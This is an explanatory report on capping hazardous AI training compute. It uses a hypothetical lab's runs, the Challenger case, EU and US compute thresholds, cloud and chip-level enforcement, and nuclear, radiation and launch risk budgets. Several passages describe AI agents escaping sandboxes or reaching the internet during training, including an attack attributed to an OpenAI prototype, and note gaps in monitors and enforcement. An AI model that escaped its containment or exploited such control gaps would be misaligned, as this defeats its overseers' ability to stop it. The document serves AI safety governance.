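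A staged restart begins with tests, then resumes training gradually under tighter limits. OpenAI did something similar in August by doing smaller runs before its largest one. The figures here are invented.

Suppose the example laboratory gives run C all of the next quarter's allowance. After the run has used 2 × 10²⁴ of its 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the network logs show that an agent has reached the internet. The interlock stops the run before serious damage occurs.

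At the central estimate, that much training should involve 0.4 serious escape attempts, of which one in 50 succeeds, for a 0.8% chance of a breach. The breach is therefore a reason to think the estimate was too low. Using the experts' earlier odds for the central rate and for rates ten times lower and higher, and assuming that they doubted only the isolation, the probability of the highest rate is now:

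(0.25 × 8%) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8% + 0.25 × 0.08% + 0.25 × 8%) ≈ 83%

The average hazard rate rises from 6 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per 10²³ FLOP. Finishing run C without repairs would carry a risk of about 0.5%, five times the tolerance for the whole quarter.

The laboratory therefore repairs the isolation and plans the remaining 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in stages:

| Stage | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the cluster | Training time | Condition for moving on |
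|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | None | None | None | The original escape no longer works, and 150 new attempts to get out all fail |
| Small | 10²³ | One-tenth | About 7 hours | The monitors catch planted violations, and a test stop works |
| Medium | 5 × 10²³ | One-quarter | About 14 hours | Staff have explained every confirmed alarm, and agents probe their surroundings no more often than before |
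| Full | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | All | About 17 hours | The run is complete |

The agents have fewer tools in the small stage. They also run on a tenth of the cluster, so they make only a tenth as many attempts before anyone hears an alarm. At the error rates assumed earlier, the small and medium stages would produce one or two confirmed but false alarms, so staff need a quick way to reset them.

Two clean stages would be weak evidence of how often agents try to escape. Even if that rate hadn't changed, the laboratory would have an 89% chance of seeing no serious attempt in 6 × 10²³ FLOP. These stages mostly test whether the equipment works. Small runs at OpenAI have the same limitation, since they can reveal common misbehaviour but could easily miss something that happens once in a large run.

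The laboratory also has to decide how much of its budget is left. At the original rate, the first part of run C used 40% of the quarter's tolerance. The rest of the run fits only if the repairs bring the average estimate down to 2 × 10⁻⁵ per 10²³ FLOP. If the risk analyst still thinks it is twice that, the run has to stop after another 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and wait for the next quarter. A stricter rule would charge the earlier training at the revised rate, which would use up the whole budget. I would choose the stricter rule because the laboratory has just learned that it was taking more risk than it had agreed to.

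### How limits drift upward

A series of reasonable decisions can raise a limit too far if each one starts from the last exception. Suppose the example laboratory allows a 10% overrun every quarter and treats the new total as the next quarter's limit. After two years, the limit has grown from 5 × 10²⁴ to about 10.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although nobody approved a doubling. At the estimated hazard rate, the laboratory would have a 98.7% chance of reaching that point without a serious break-out. If the true rate were ten times higher, the chance would still be about 88%. The managers would probably take their clean record as proof that the overruns were safe.

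The best-studied case of this kind of drift is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and under the original design hot gas was never supposed to damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had. Staff at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, calculated that a ring could lose more material and still seal, so they accepted the damage and came to expect it as it recurred on later flights.

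In 1985 engineers found that gas had leaked past a main O-ring in a space shuttle booster and eroded the backup ring. NASA imposed a launch constraint, which formally barred flights until the problem was dealt with, but then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last one. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

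The forecast for the launch was unusually cold, and Thiokol's engineers advised against flying at temperatures below those of any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's management reversed the advice. Some of the engineers later testified that they felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. Their case also looked weaker than it was because they compared only the flights with damaged rings. When the commission included the flights without ring damage, it found damage on all four launches with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

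The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), calls this pattern the normalisation of deviance. She argues that NASA's managers mostly followed their own rules and sincerely believed the risk was acceptable, while the commission put more weight on schedule pressure and poor communication. If Vaughan is right, honest managers and complete paperwork are not enough to prevent drift, and each review has to compare the latest exception with the original limit rather than the last flight.

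AI companies have left room for similar drift. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. If several companies had such a clause, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their limits. In November 2026 OpenAI also proposed that limits on superintelligence could change as confidence in safety techniques grows. This is reasonable if the confidence comes from hard tests, but people also become confident because nothing has gone wrong yet.

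### Keeping a raised limit from becoming the norm

Expiry dates are the simplest protection. If the example laboratory raises its allowance to 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for one quarter, the next quarter should start again at 5 × 10²⁴, so that the team has to argue for the whole increase each time. An automatically expiring override covers only a single run, so increases to the overall limit need to expire too.

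Raising a limit should also be harder than lowering it. One safety officer could lower the limit immediately after a worrying result. Raising it could require new test evidence, approval from the people who sign off hazardous runs, and a decision on a fixed date when no half-finished run is waiting. The team asking for more compute would have to show that the increase is safe. Thiokol's engineers felt that this burden of proof had been reversed before the Challenger launch, so that they had to show the launch was unsafe. The drawback is that a limit may stay too low after safeguards improve. A quarterly review would keep that delay short and give teams less reason to evade the limit than if it never moved.

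The board's quarterly count of overrides can reveal drift that doesn't show in single reports. The six O-ring waivers might have looked very different to a senior official who saw them together. After the third override of a limit in a year, the laboratory could suspend further overrides until the board's safety committee has reviewed the limit. The quarterly report should also list every hazardous run, including those without alarms, so that readers can compare the runs that caused trouble with those that didn't.

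## Enforcement from outside: laws, cloud providers and chips

A developer that sets its own budget can also raise it, and competition gives it a reason to. WPXI reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that stops a run when it has used up its budget loses ground to any rival without one.

According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei argues that even one company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger people. If five developers each had an independent 90% chance of keeping a voluntary limit for a year, the chance that all five would keep it would be only 59%. An outside enforcer could hold them all to the same limit. Governments, cloud companies that rent out chips, and chipmakers could each do part of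 the enforcement.

### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union and some American states use training compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. These thresholds do not cap compute, so a developer that reaches one may continue training.

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. A model trained with more compute than that is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and it can designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk.

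A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies allocate compute before they start training, so they usually know early whether they will reach the threshold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission's guidelines may require notification before training is complete. The developer can argue in its notification that the model is safe despite its size.

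Suppose the example laboratory used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain its model and then started run C. The model's total would pass 10²⁵ FLOP about 28 hours into run C, when the run was four-fifths complete. The laboratory should have told the Commission when it planned the run, but crossing the threshold would not interrupt the run.

The EU AI Act may not apply if the laboratory does not release the model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. This is a serious gap, since OpenAI never meant to release the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

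California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, including later fine-tuning and RL. Developers that exceed it and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, so the law covers some work before a model's release. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and imposes similar duties, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

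These thresholds are too high to help with a budget for hazardous RL. At 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a quarter, the example laboratory could train the same model for nearly five years before it reached 10²⁶.

The duties also depend on companies documenting their practices honestly. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and use another in practice.

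An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to requiring an interlock. Before training a model above the bill's threshold, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down promptly and completely, even during training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

### What the European Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that escalate in sequence:

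1. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and information.
2. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and request access, including to source code.
3. It can request that the developer comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

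The European Commission's *Article 93* page, which sets out the third power, doesn't mention training. A request to reduce a serious risk might include suspending further training of a model already on sale, but this would be a new use of the rule. The state laws in California and New York don't explicitly let officials stop a run either. A court could in principle order a company to stop, but only if somebody brought a case. Run C takes 35 hours, so a procedure that starts after the run begins will probably end too late to stop it. For runs this fast, a regulator would need to approve them in advance or have a machine enforce the limit.

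So far the Commission has mostly asked for information. It sent its first formal requests in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market.

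In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and which took place in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that formal investigations could follow.

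Staffing is another limit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people in July. Christoph cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Amodei's proposal to let regulators block training

In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving officials the power to stop or discourage the release of any model with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe. Amodei's November essay extends the proposal to training. According to マイナビニュース, government agencies or third parties they license would carry out mandatory tests and audits. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could follow a defined procedure to stop its release, internal use or training.

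Developers would also have to assess the risks before they began training a new frontier model. A regulator could then object before training started, and the rule would cover prototypes that a company never planned to sell.

Critics accuse Amodei of regulatory capture, where an industry shapes its own regulation to keep competitors out. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that his June essay would draw this accusation. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026) answers in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

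The website Freedom Bunker is a weak source, but it covers the objections in detail. It quotes the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam, who thinks that rules aimed at laboratories with large legal teams would let those laboratories write the rules and shut everyone else out. The objection has some merit, because a new competitor might find it harder than Anthropic to pay for audits. But Amodei's proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most startups would be exempt. A power to block dangerous training would also first affect the companies with the most capable models, including Amodei's own.

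Le Pogam's stronger objection is that the essay discusses at length how to make AI behave as intended, but never how to make the regulators who could shut it down behave as intended. An official could block a run to punish a company or help its rival. Anthropic's June proposal itself warned against overly broad regulatory power. A law could reduce this danger by listing narrow grounds for a block, requiring published reasons, making each block expire after a few weeks and allowing a quick appeal to a court.

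A legal limit on compute leaves much less room for abuse than a limit on capability, because the official only has to show that a run exceeded it. Under a capability limit, the official also has to judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough. thezvi has the opposite worry, that tests and audits won't be enforceable, and he would like Anthropic to explain how to enforce them.

### Cloud providers

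Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which already have contracts with their customers and physical control of the machines. A government could ask these companies to do three things:

- check who a customer is before renting it a large cluster;
- report jobs above a set size;
- refuse or cut off service when a customer exceeds its limit.

Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when one trained a large model. The department hadn't finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order a year later. SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to make similar checks and be able to shut down a customer's training promptly. InfoCom reports that Amodei now wants the United States to cut off remote access from China to data centres.

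A provider can see how many chips a customer rents, for how long, how much power they draw and how much data moves between them. From this it can calculate an upper limit on compute. If the example laboratory rented its cluster, the provider would know that run C used 100,000 chips for 125,000 seconds. At each chip's peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that is 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is two and a half times the true figure, because the chips achieve only 40% of their peak. A provider that reported the upper limit would wrongly place run C alone above the EU threshold. For a more accurate estimate, it would need the customer's utilisation figures or its own measurements.

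Encryption can hide the customer's code and data, so the provider may not know which model is running or which tools it has. Pretraining is easier to recognise than RL because it produces fairly regular traffic between chips. RL mixes weight updates with text generation, which looks much like running a finished model for users. A provider can therefore enforce a limit on total compute much better than a limit on hazardous compute, unless the customer labels its jobs and an auditor checks the labels.

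A customer could also divide a run among several providers. If four providers each supplied a quarter of run C, each would see 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Splitting weight adjustment between distant sites is difficult, but agents can make their attempts almost anywhere. Only an agency that received reports from every provider could calculate the total.

Checks by cloud companies don't cover developers that use their own data centres. Some providers also have financial reasons not to cut off a developer. Amazon and Google, for example, both rent chips to Anthropic and are major investors in it. A threat to refuse service is therefore more credible if the law requires the provider to carry it out.

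A cloud provider could be a valuable second channel for a laboratory's interlock, because it can cut power or network access without using any software that the laboratory's staff or agents control.

### Licences that expire on the chip

A chip could also enforce a limit wherever it is. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include "offline licensing" among 11 mechanisms for preventing very large training runs. It could work like this:

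1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity number, a protected counter and a key for checking the regulator's digital signature.
2. The owner applies for an allowance and sends the regulator the chip's number and a one-time code that the chip has generated.
3. The regulator signs a licence for that chip, that code and a set amount of computation.
4. The chip checks the signature and adds the amount to its counter. The one-time code prevents the owner from using the same licence twice.
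5. The counter falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops or slows sharply until the owner installs a new licence.

The owner can carry the licence to the machine as a file, so the method suits a cluster with no internet connection. To enforce the example laboratory's budget of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on its 100,000 chips, the regulator would license 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip, enough for about 35 hours at full speed.

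The chips would then stop for harmless work too, because the budget is only 1.6% of what the cluster can do in a quarter and a simple counter can't distinguish hazardous operations from the rest.

One solution is to reserve some chips for hazardous training. About 1,600 of the laboratory's chips, running continuously for 90 days, can do just under 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If hazardous jobs could run only on those chips, the laboratory couldn't meaningfully exceed its budget, even if its meter were broken. Al Ramiah and colleagues list a related mechanism, the fixed set. It would restrict which chips can work together, so that an owner couldn't combine small groups into a large cluster.

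On 1,600 chips, Run A would take about five weeks instead of 14 hours, which researchers would hate. But its agents would make about 58,000 attempts an hour rather than 3.6 million, so staff would have far more time to notice a problem and respond. This may be a good trade for a laboratory worried about break-outs.

### Checking the workload on the chip

A more ambitious design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees or flexHEG, adds a second processor that checks each job against a set of rules. It sits between the AI chip and the rest of the machine, inside a case that disables the chip if opened. Before a job starts, the developer supplies a signed description of it. The second processor compares this description with the instructions and data that reach the AI chip, and cuts off the data if the two don't match. In a large cluster, these processors would also exchange signed totals,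 because no chip can measure a whole run alone.

Such a system could check which model a job loads and whether the job changes that model's weights, so it could count only some jobs against the budget. It couldn't easily detect whether an agent has internet access, because that depends on other machines. A laboratory would therefore still need network controls.

Neither system is ready, though current data-centre chips have some of the parts, such as firmware that loads only if the manufacturer has signed it and a way to prove which software is running. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready for deployment. Even if manufacturers started making these changes now, older chips would remain in use for years.

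The security problems are also serious. The owner physically possesses the chip and may be a government with skilled engineers. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue unlimited licences, and one flaw in the firmware could affect every chip of the same type.

An attacker might use a built-in shutdown mechanism to switch off chips that hospitals or power companies rely on. Nvidia, which makes most advanced AI chips, argued in 2025 that built-in kill switches would help hackers and hostile governments. This is a good reason not to put a remote stop command in every chip. The objection is weaker for an offline licence, which needs no outside connection, but a regulator could still shut down a data centre by refusing to renew its licence. Requiring signatures from several independent bodies would make a stolen key less useful and make it harder for one official to change the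 rules.

Proposed American legislation has a narrower aim. In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to pass three bills, which thezvi names as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, so none was yet law. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify the location of export-controlled chips, to catch smuggling. AI Overwatch would give Congress a say over sales of advanced chips to China, and MATCH concerns exports of chipmaking equipment. None would limit how much computation a chip does, but verified locations would help a regulator know which clusters exist, and it needs to know that to enforce a cap on all of them.

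### Proposals for national and global caps

Some proposals would forbid training above a set size. They differ by a factor of 1,000 in where they would put the limit.

| Proposal | Limits | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony Aguirre's plan | No training above 10²⁷ FLOP, and no running of models above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Registration of training above 10²⁵ FLOP | The United States first, then an international agency |
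| Compute Pause Button | No fixed number. Examples are 10²⁵ FLOP for a run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster | Regulators under a global agreement, with limits built into chips |
| Draft agreement from MIRI | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and no later training above 10²³ FLOP. Monitoring of clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent | A coalition of states led by the United States and China, with its own technical body |
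| Two-threshold forum proposal | No fixed number. Inspectors oversee runs above the lower threshold, and runs above the upper one are forbidden by default | State or international inspectors and an expert board |

Aguirre, a physicist who heads the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, sets out his plan in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*. The US government would begin by asking companies not to start any run above the cap. Chips in any cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor" that receives data on their use. About 1,000 of the example laboratory's chips would reach that speed at peak. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could lower the cap as algorithms improved.

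Unlike the limit on total compute, the speed limit is meant to restrict how much work a model can do before anyone reacts. The example laboratory's whole cluster peaks at exactly 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the fastest that Aguirre's plan would allow for running a model.

Al Ramiah and colleagues, who proposed the Compute Pause Button, focus on how to enforce a cap rather than where to set it. They compare enforcement to income tax. A chip that blocks an unlicensed run is like withholding tax from wages, and inspecting a data centre's logs is like a later audit. Under their proposal, an expert panel would revise the cap whenever a model matched the best earlier results with less compute.

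The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposes by far the strictest limits. Pretraining the example laboratory's model would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over the main cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, and run A would exceed the limit on later training 20 times over. The draft would require monitoring of even very small clusters, because a low cap is easier to break in secret. Sixteen of the laboratory's chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring couldn't break the main cap quickly.

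The forum proposal has the most detailed rules for a run in progress. Inspectors would test the model at several points, using a fixed share of the run's compute, and could pause training if the model seemed too dangerous for the safeguards in place, though the company could appeal. Both thresholds would rise slightly every day so that ending a pause wouldn't cause a sudden burst of progress, and experts could vote to lower them after an advance in algorithms. A run above the upper threshold would need a supermajority of the expert board and the consent of every participating state, so one state could probably block it forever.

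Both Aguirre and the forum proposal count the compute behind a model's training data. If the example laboratory trained a new model on the best attempts from run A, the new model's total would be more than 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because it would include the pretraining and RL of the model that produced those attempts. This closes a large loophole. However, Aguirre would exclude the compute used for trial models that people decide to discard. That makes sense for estimating the final model's capability, but a trial model can break out before anyone discards it, as OpenAI's prototype did.

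None of the four is a budget for hazardous training, since a company could train many models just below the cap. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would also let the example laboratory use 200 times its quarterly budget on one model, with no limit on how quickly it did so. Aguirre proposes a separate rule that would help, requiring a national authority to approve the safety plan before anyone trains a highly autonomous, general and intelligent system, whatever its size.

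A cap in one country could also move training elsewhere. To prevent this, Aguirre proposes withholding advanced chips from countries that refuse to join. Amodei rejects a halt to development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His objection is much weaker against a cap that China also accepted and outsiders could verify, but no such agreement exists. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU is interested in a global AI deal now that the US midterm elections are over.

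## How other industries budget risk

No AI developer has published a numerical budget that a machine enforces, but several other industries have worked under comparable limits for years. American nuclear operators budget the probability of an accident, and radiation workers have a yearly dose limit. Launch companies must keep the expected number of casualties below a fixed figure, and stockbrokers must block orders that would exceed a credit limit. Some online services stop releasing new features after too many failures. In all of these fields, people have had to decide what to count, what to do when the budget runs out, and who may let the work restart.

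### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American power reactors. Every licence includes technical specifications, which list the limits the reactor must stay within and the equipment that must work. The strictest are safety limits on quantities such as pressure, which protect the barriers that hold in radioactive material. Under the federal rules in the eCFR, an operator that exceeds a safety limit must shut down the reactor, notify the NRC and record the cause, and can't restart the reactor until the NRC authorises it.

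Operators set the automatic shutdown to act before the reactor reaches a safety limit, because stopping takes time. The example laboratory's interlock stops a run only at the next saved state, so the run can exceed the budget by up to 1.4%. The laboratory could keep the run within budget by setting the interlock to act at 4.93 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁴.

Other specifications concern equipment. For each safety task, a plant usually has at least two sets of pumps, valves or generators, called trains, and one train is enough to do the job. If one breaks, the reactor can keep running for a fixed time while staff repair it. In an example from the NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, the operator has seven days. If it misses that deadline, it must shut the reactor down within six hours and bring it to a cold state within 36 hours.

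A fixed deadline doesn't depend on what else is out of service, although a broken pump is more dangerous if a backup generator is also under repair. Plants with NRC approval can therefore calculate a risk-informed completion time, a deadline based on the plant's current condition. They use a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the failure rates of many parts to estimate how often the reactor's core would be damaged. The deadline comes when the broken equipment has added 10⁻⁵ to the probability of core damage, or 10⁻⁶ to the probability of a large early release of radioactive material.

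NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026) gives the formula for the added probability:

Added probability = added core-damage frequency per year × hours ÷ 8,760

The time allowed for a repair is how long the added probability takes to reach 10⁻⁵. If a fault adds 10⁻³ a year, the operator has 10⁻⁵ ÷ 10⁻³ = 0.01 years, or 3.65 days. A fault that adds 10⁻⁴ a year would allow 36.5 days, but the NRC caps the time at 30 days, however low the calculated risk is. The operator must also take extra measures, such as postponing other risky work or speeding up the repair, once the added probability passes, or is likely to pass, a tenth of the 10⁻⁵ limit.

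| Added core-damage frequency | Time until extra measures | Calculated time | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ a year | 8.8 hours | 3.65 days | 3.65 days |
| 10⁻⁴ a year | 3.65 days | 36.5 days | 30 days |
| 10⁻⁵ a year | Not reached | 365 days | 30 days |

The top row applies only to unexpected faults. An operator may not deliberately put a plant into a condition where the total core-damage frequency exceeds 10⁻³ a year, and a plant with nothing broken already has some risk, which counts toward that total. Operators can also use the calculated time only to extend a fixed deadline. A calculated time of 3.65 days would extend a 24-hour deadline but not a seven-day one.

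The deadline moves when conditions change. Suppose a fault that raises the plant's risk by 10⁻⁴ a year has lasted ten days when a second fault brings the increase to 10⁻³ a year. The plant has already used 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ of its allowance. At the new rate, the remaining 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ will last about 2.7 days, so the deadline is now less than 13 days after the first fault instead of 30. Staff have at most 12 hours to recalculate after an unexpected change, during which the second fault would use another 14% of the allowance.

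The example laboratory could use the same arithmetic if part of its protection failed during a run. At full speed, its cluster uses about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ of risk per hour, from a quarterly tolerance of 10⁻³. Suppose a backup monitor fails when half the tolerance is left, doubling the hazard rate. The remaining tolerance would then last about 8.7 hours instead of 17.4. The run could continue during that time while engineers repaired the monitor, but nobody should start a new run without the backup monitor working.

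#### Limits on the calculation itself

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't let an operator use a calculated repair deadline when both trains of a two-train system have failed, even if the estimated risk is very low. A laboratory could likewise refuse any extension when it has no working boundary monitor.

Operators must also allow for failures with a shared cause. When one pump breaks, staff have to raise the risk estimate or take extra steps to protect its twin until they have ruled out the same defect there. Similarly, after an agent escapes from one sandbox, a laboratory should assume that its other sandboxes have the same hole until tests show otherwise.

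Plants also track the total risk across the whole programme. Each extension can add up to 10⁻⁵, but all extensions together should add less than 10⁻⁵ a year to the core-damage frequency, and the plant's total should stay below 10⁻⁴ a year. One extension that used its full allowance would therefore use up about the whole year's limit. According to NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026), inspectors check that each plant tracks this risk over 52 weeks. They also check the baseline, because a model that assumes some equipment is always under repair makes the risk added by a real repair look smaller than it is.

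An operator that underestimates its risk faces consequences even if nothing goes wrong. The NRC subtracts the operator's estimate from the correct figure and grades the difference, with credit for protective measures. Suppose an operator thinks a 30-day repair adds risk at a rate of 10⁻⁴ a year, when the correct rate is 10⁻³. It would estimate the added risk over the 30 days as 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 8.2 × 10⁻⁵, a shortfall of about 7 × 10⁻⁵. Without credit for protective measures, that would be a "yellow" finding, the second most serious of four colours. If the operator's calculation looks unreliable, NRC analysts can redo it.

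AI developers face nothing similar. An embedded evaluator could fill part of that gap by recalculating a few estimates each quarter and reporting the largest shortfall to the board.

### Radiation work

People who work with radiation have a personal radiation budget. eCFR's *Occupational Dose Limits* sets the main limit for adults at 5 rem (50 millisieverts) a year. Both units measure the energy the body absorbs, weighted for how harmful the radiation is. A badge records radiation from outside the body, and air samples or tests on the worker show how much radioactive material has got inside.

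Employers must plan jobs so that no worker exceeds the annual radiation limit of 5 rem; no machine stops the work at that point. A worker who reaches the limit does other work until the next year. Doses from different employers count toward the same limit, so someone who received 2 rem from a previous employer this year can receive only 3 from the next. Under the proposed rule for AI training, a saved state's hazardous compute would likewise count in any new job that uses it.

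Workers can receive dose from outside and inside the body at once, so the rules add fractions of separate limits:

(external dose ÷ its limit) + (intake ÷ its limit) ≤ 1

A worker who has received 2 of the 5 rem from radiation outside the body has used 40% of the allowance, and may take in up to 60% of the yearly limit for inhaled material. A laboratory could combine its limits on training and evaluations in the same way. Suppose it would allow 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of hazardous training with no evaluations, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of hazardous evaluations with no training. If it used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training, which is 60% of the training limit, it could use the remaining 40% of its allowance for evaluations, which is 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

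Under the rules for contaminated air, an employer that knows which radioactive substances are present, but not the concentration of every one, must apply the strictest limit for any of them. It may ignore a substance whose concentration is below 10% of its limit, but only if the percentages for all the ignored substances add up to no more than 30%. Exemptions for small training experiments also need an overall limit of this kind.

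#### Five-year limits and planning targets

The American limit resets each year, so a worker could legally receive 250 millisieverts in five years. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards are stricter, allowing an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years and no more than 50 in any one year. A worker who received 50 in the first year could receive only 50 more over the next four.

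A laboratory could add an annual limit to its quarterly one for the same reason. If it allowed 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a quarter but only 12 × 10²⁴ a year, a team that used its full allowance in two quarters would have 2 × 10²⁴ left for the other two. Teams would then be less likely to treat the quarterly limit as a routine target.

Many employers also plan to a figure below the dose limit. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, calls this a dose constraint. Managers set it in advance for one job or one source of radiation, and they investigate if a dose exceeds it. American rules set a constraint for the public but not for workers. Most licensed sites must keep the yearly dose that anyone nearby could get from their airborne emissions below 0.1 millisieverts. A site that exceeds this must report it and promptly correct the cause, according to the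 Code of Federal Regulations' *Occupational Dose Limits* (2018). In the terms used for AI training, the constraint is a threshold and the 5-rem limit is a cap on each person's yearly total.

Besides staying within the limit, American employers must keep doses as low as is reasonably achievable, which means taking sensible precautions even for a worker far below 5 rem (0.05 sieverts). Regulators assume that every extra unit of dose adds some risk of cancer, although scientists dispute whether this is true at very low doses. The International Commission estimates the risk for adult workers at roughly 4% per sievert, so a year at the American limit would carry a risk of about 0.2%.

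Radiation dose corresponds to FLOP in a training budget, and the 4% cancer estimate corresponds to the hazard rate. Researchers based the cancer estimate mainly on decades of medical records from survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. People's bodies respond to radiation in much the same way from one year to the next, but a laboratory's hazard rate could change with its next model.

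#### A separate allowance for exceptions

American rules let an employer authorise an extra radiation dose in exceptional situations when there is no practical alternative. The employer must approve this "planned special exposure" in writing beforehand and tell the workers about the dose and its risks. It must then report to the regulator, and tell each worker their estimated dose within 30 days.

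Extra dose under these exceptions can't exceed 5 rem in a year or 25 rem in a lifetime. Any dose above the ordinary limit, including from an accident, reduces this allowance. A worker who accidentally received 7 rem this year, 2 rem over the ordinary limit, would have 3 rem of the allowance left for the year.

The example laboratory could limit its overrides in the same way. It might allow total overruns of 5 × 10²³ FLOP a year, a tenth of one quarter's budget. If a slow interlock let a run overshoot by 7 × 10²² FLOP, only 4.3 × 10²³ would remain for deliberate overruns. Managers would then have a reason to repair slow interlocks, and would have to take earlier overruns into account when considering a new exception.

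### Rocket launches

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the United States. Its launch rules, now in Part 450, limit the expected number of casualties (deaths or serious injuries) among the public as a whole to 100 in a million (10⁻⁴) per launch. No single member of the public may face a risk above one in a million (10⁻⁶).

An expected number is an average over everything that might happen. For one stretch of a flight, a simplified calculation is:

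Expected casualties = chance of failure × area that debris would make dangerous × people per unit of area

Suppose a rocket has a 2% chance of failing over a region with five people per square kilometre, and its debris would endanger 1,000 square metres, or 0.001 square kilometres. The expected number of casualties is 0.02 × 0.001 × 5 = 10⁻⁴, exactly the limit. The company could reduce this number by choosing a route over fewer people, without making the rocket more reliable. Similarly, a laboratory can reduce harm without making its agents better behaved, for instance by training them where they can reach fewer outside systems.

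The launch limit caps the risk of each flight but sets no budget for total risk across flights. A company that launched 150 times a year at the full limit would cause 0.015 expected casualties a year, and doubling its launches would double that number.

#### Destroying a rocket that leaves its route

If a failing rocket could hurt many people, the company needs a way to end the flight. Before launch, its engineers define the limits of safe flight and the rules for ending it. If the rocket crosses a limit, the flight safety system shuts down its engines or breaks it apart with explosives, so that the debris falls in a safer area.

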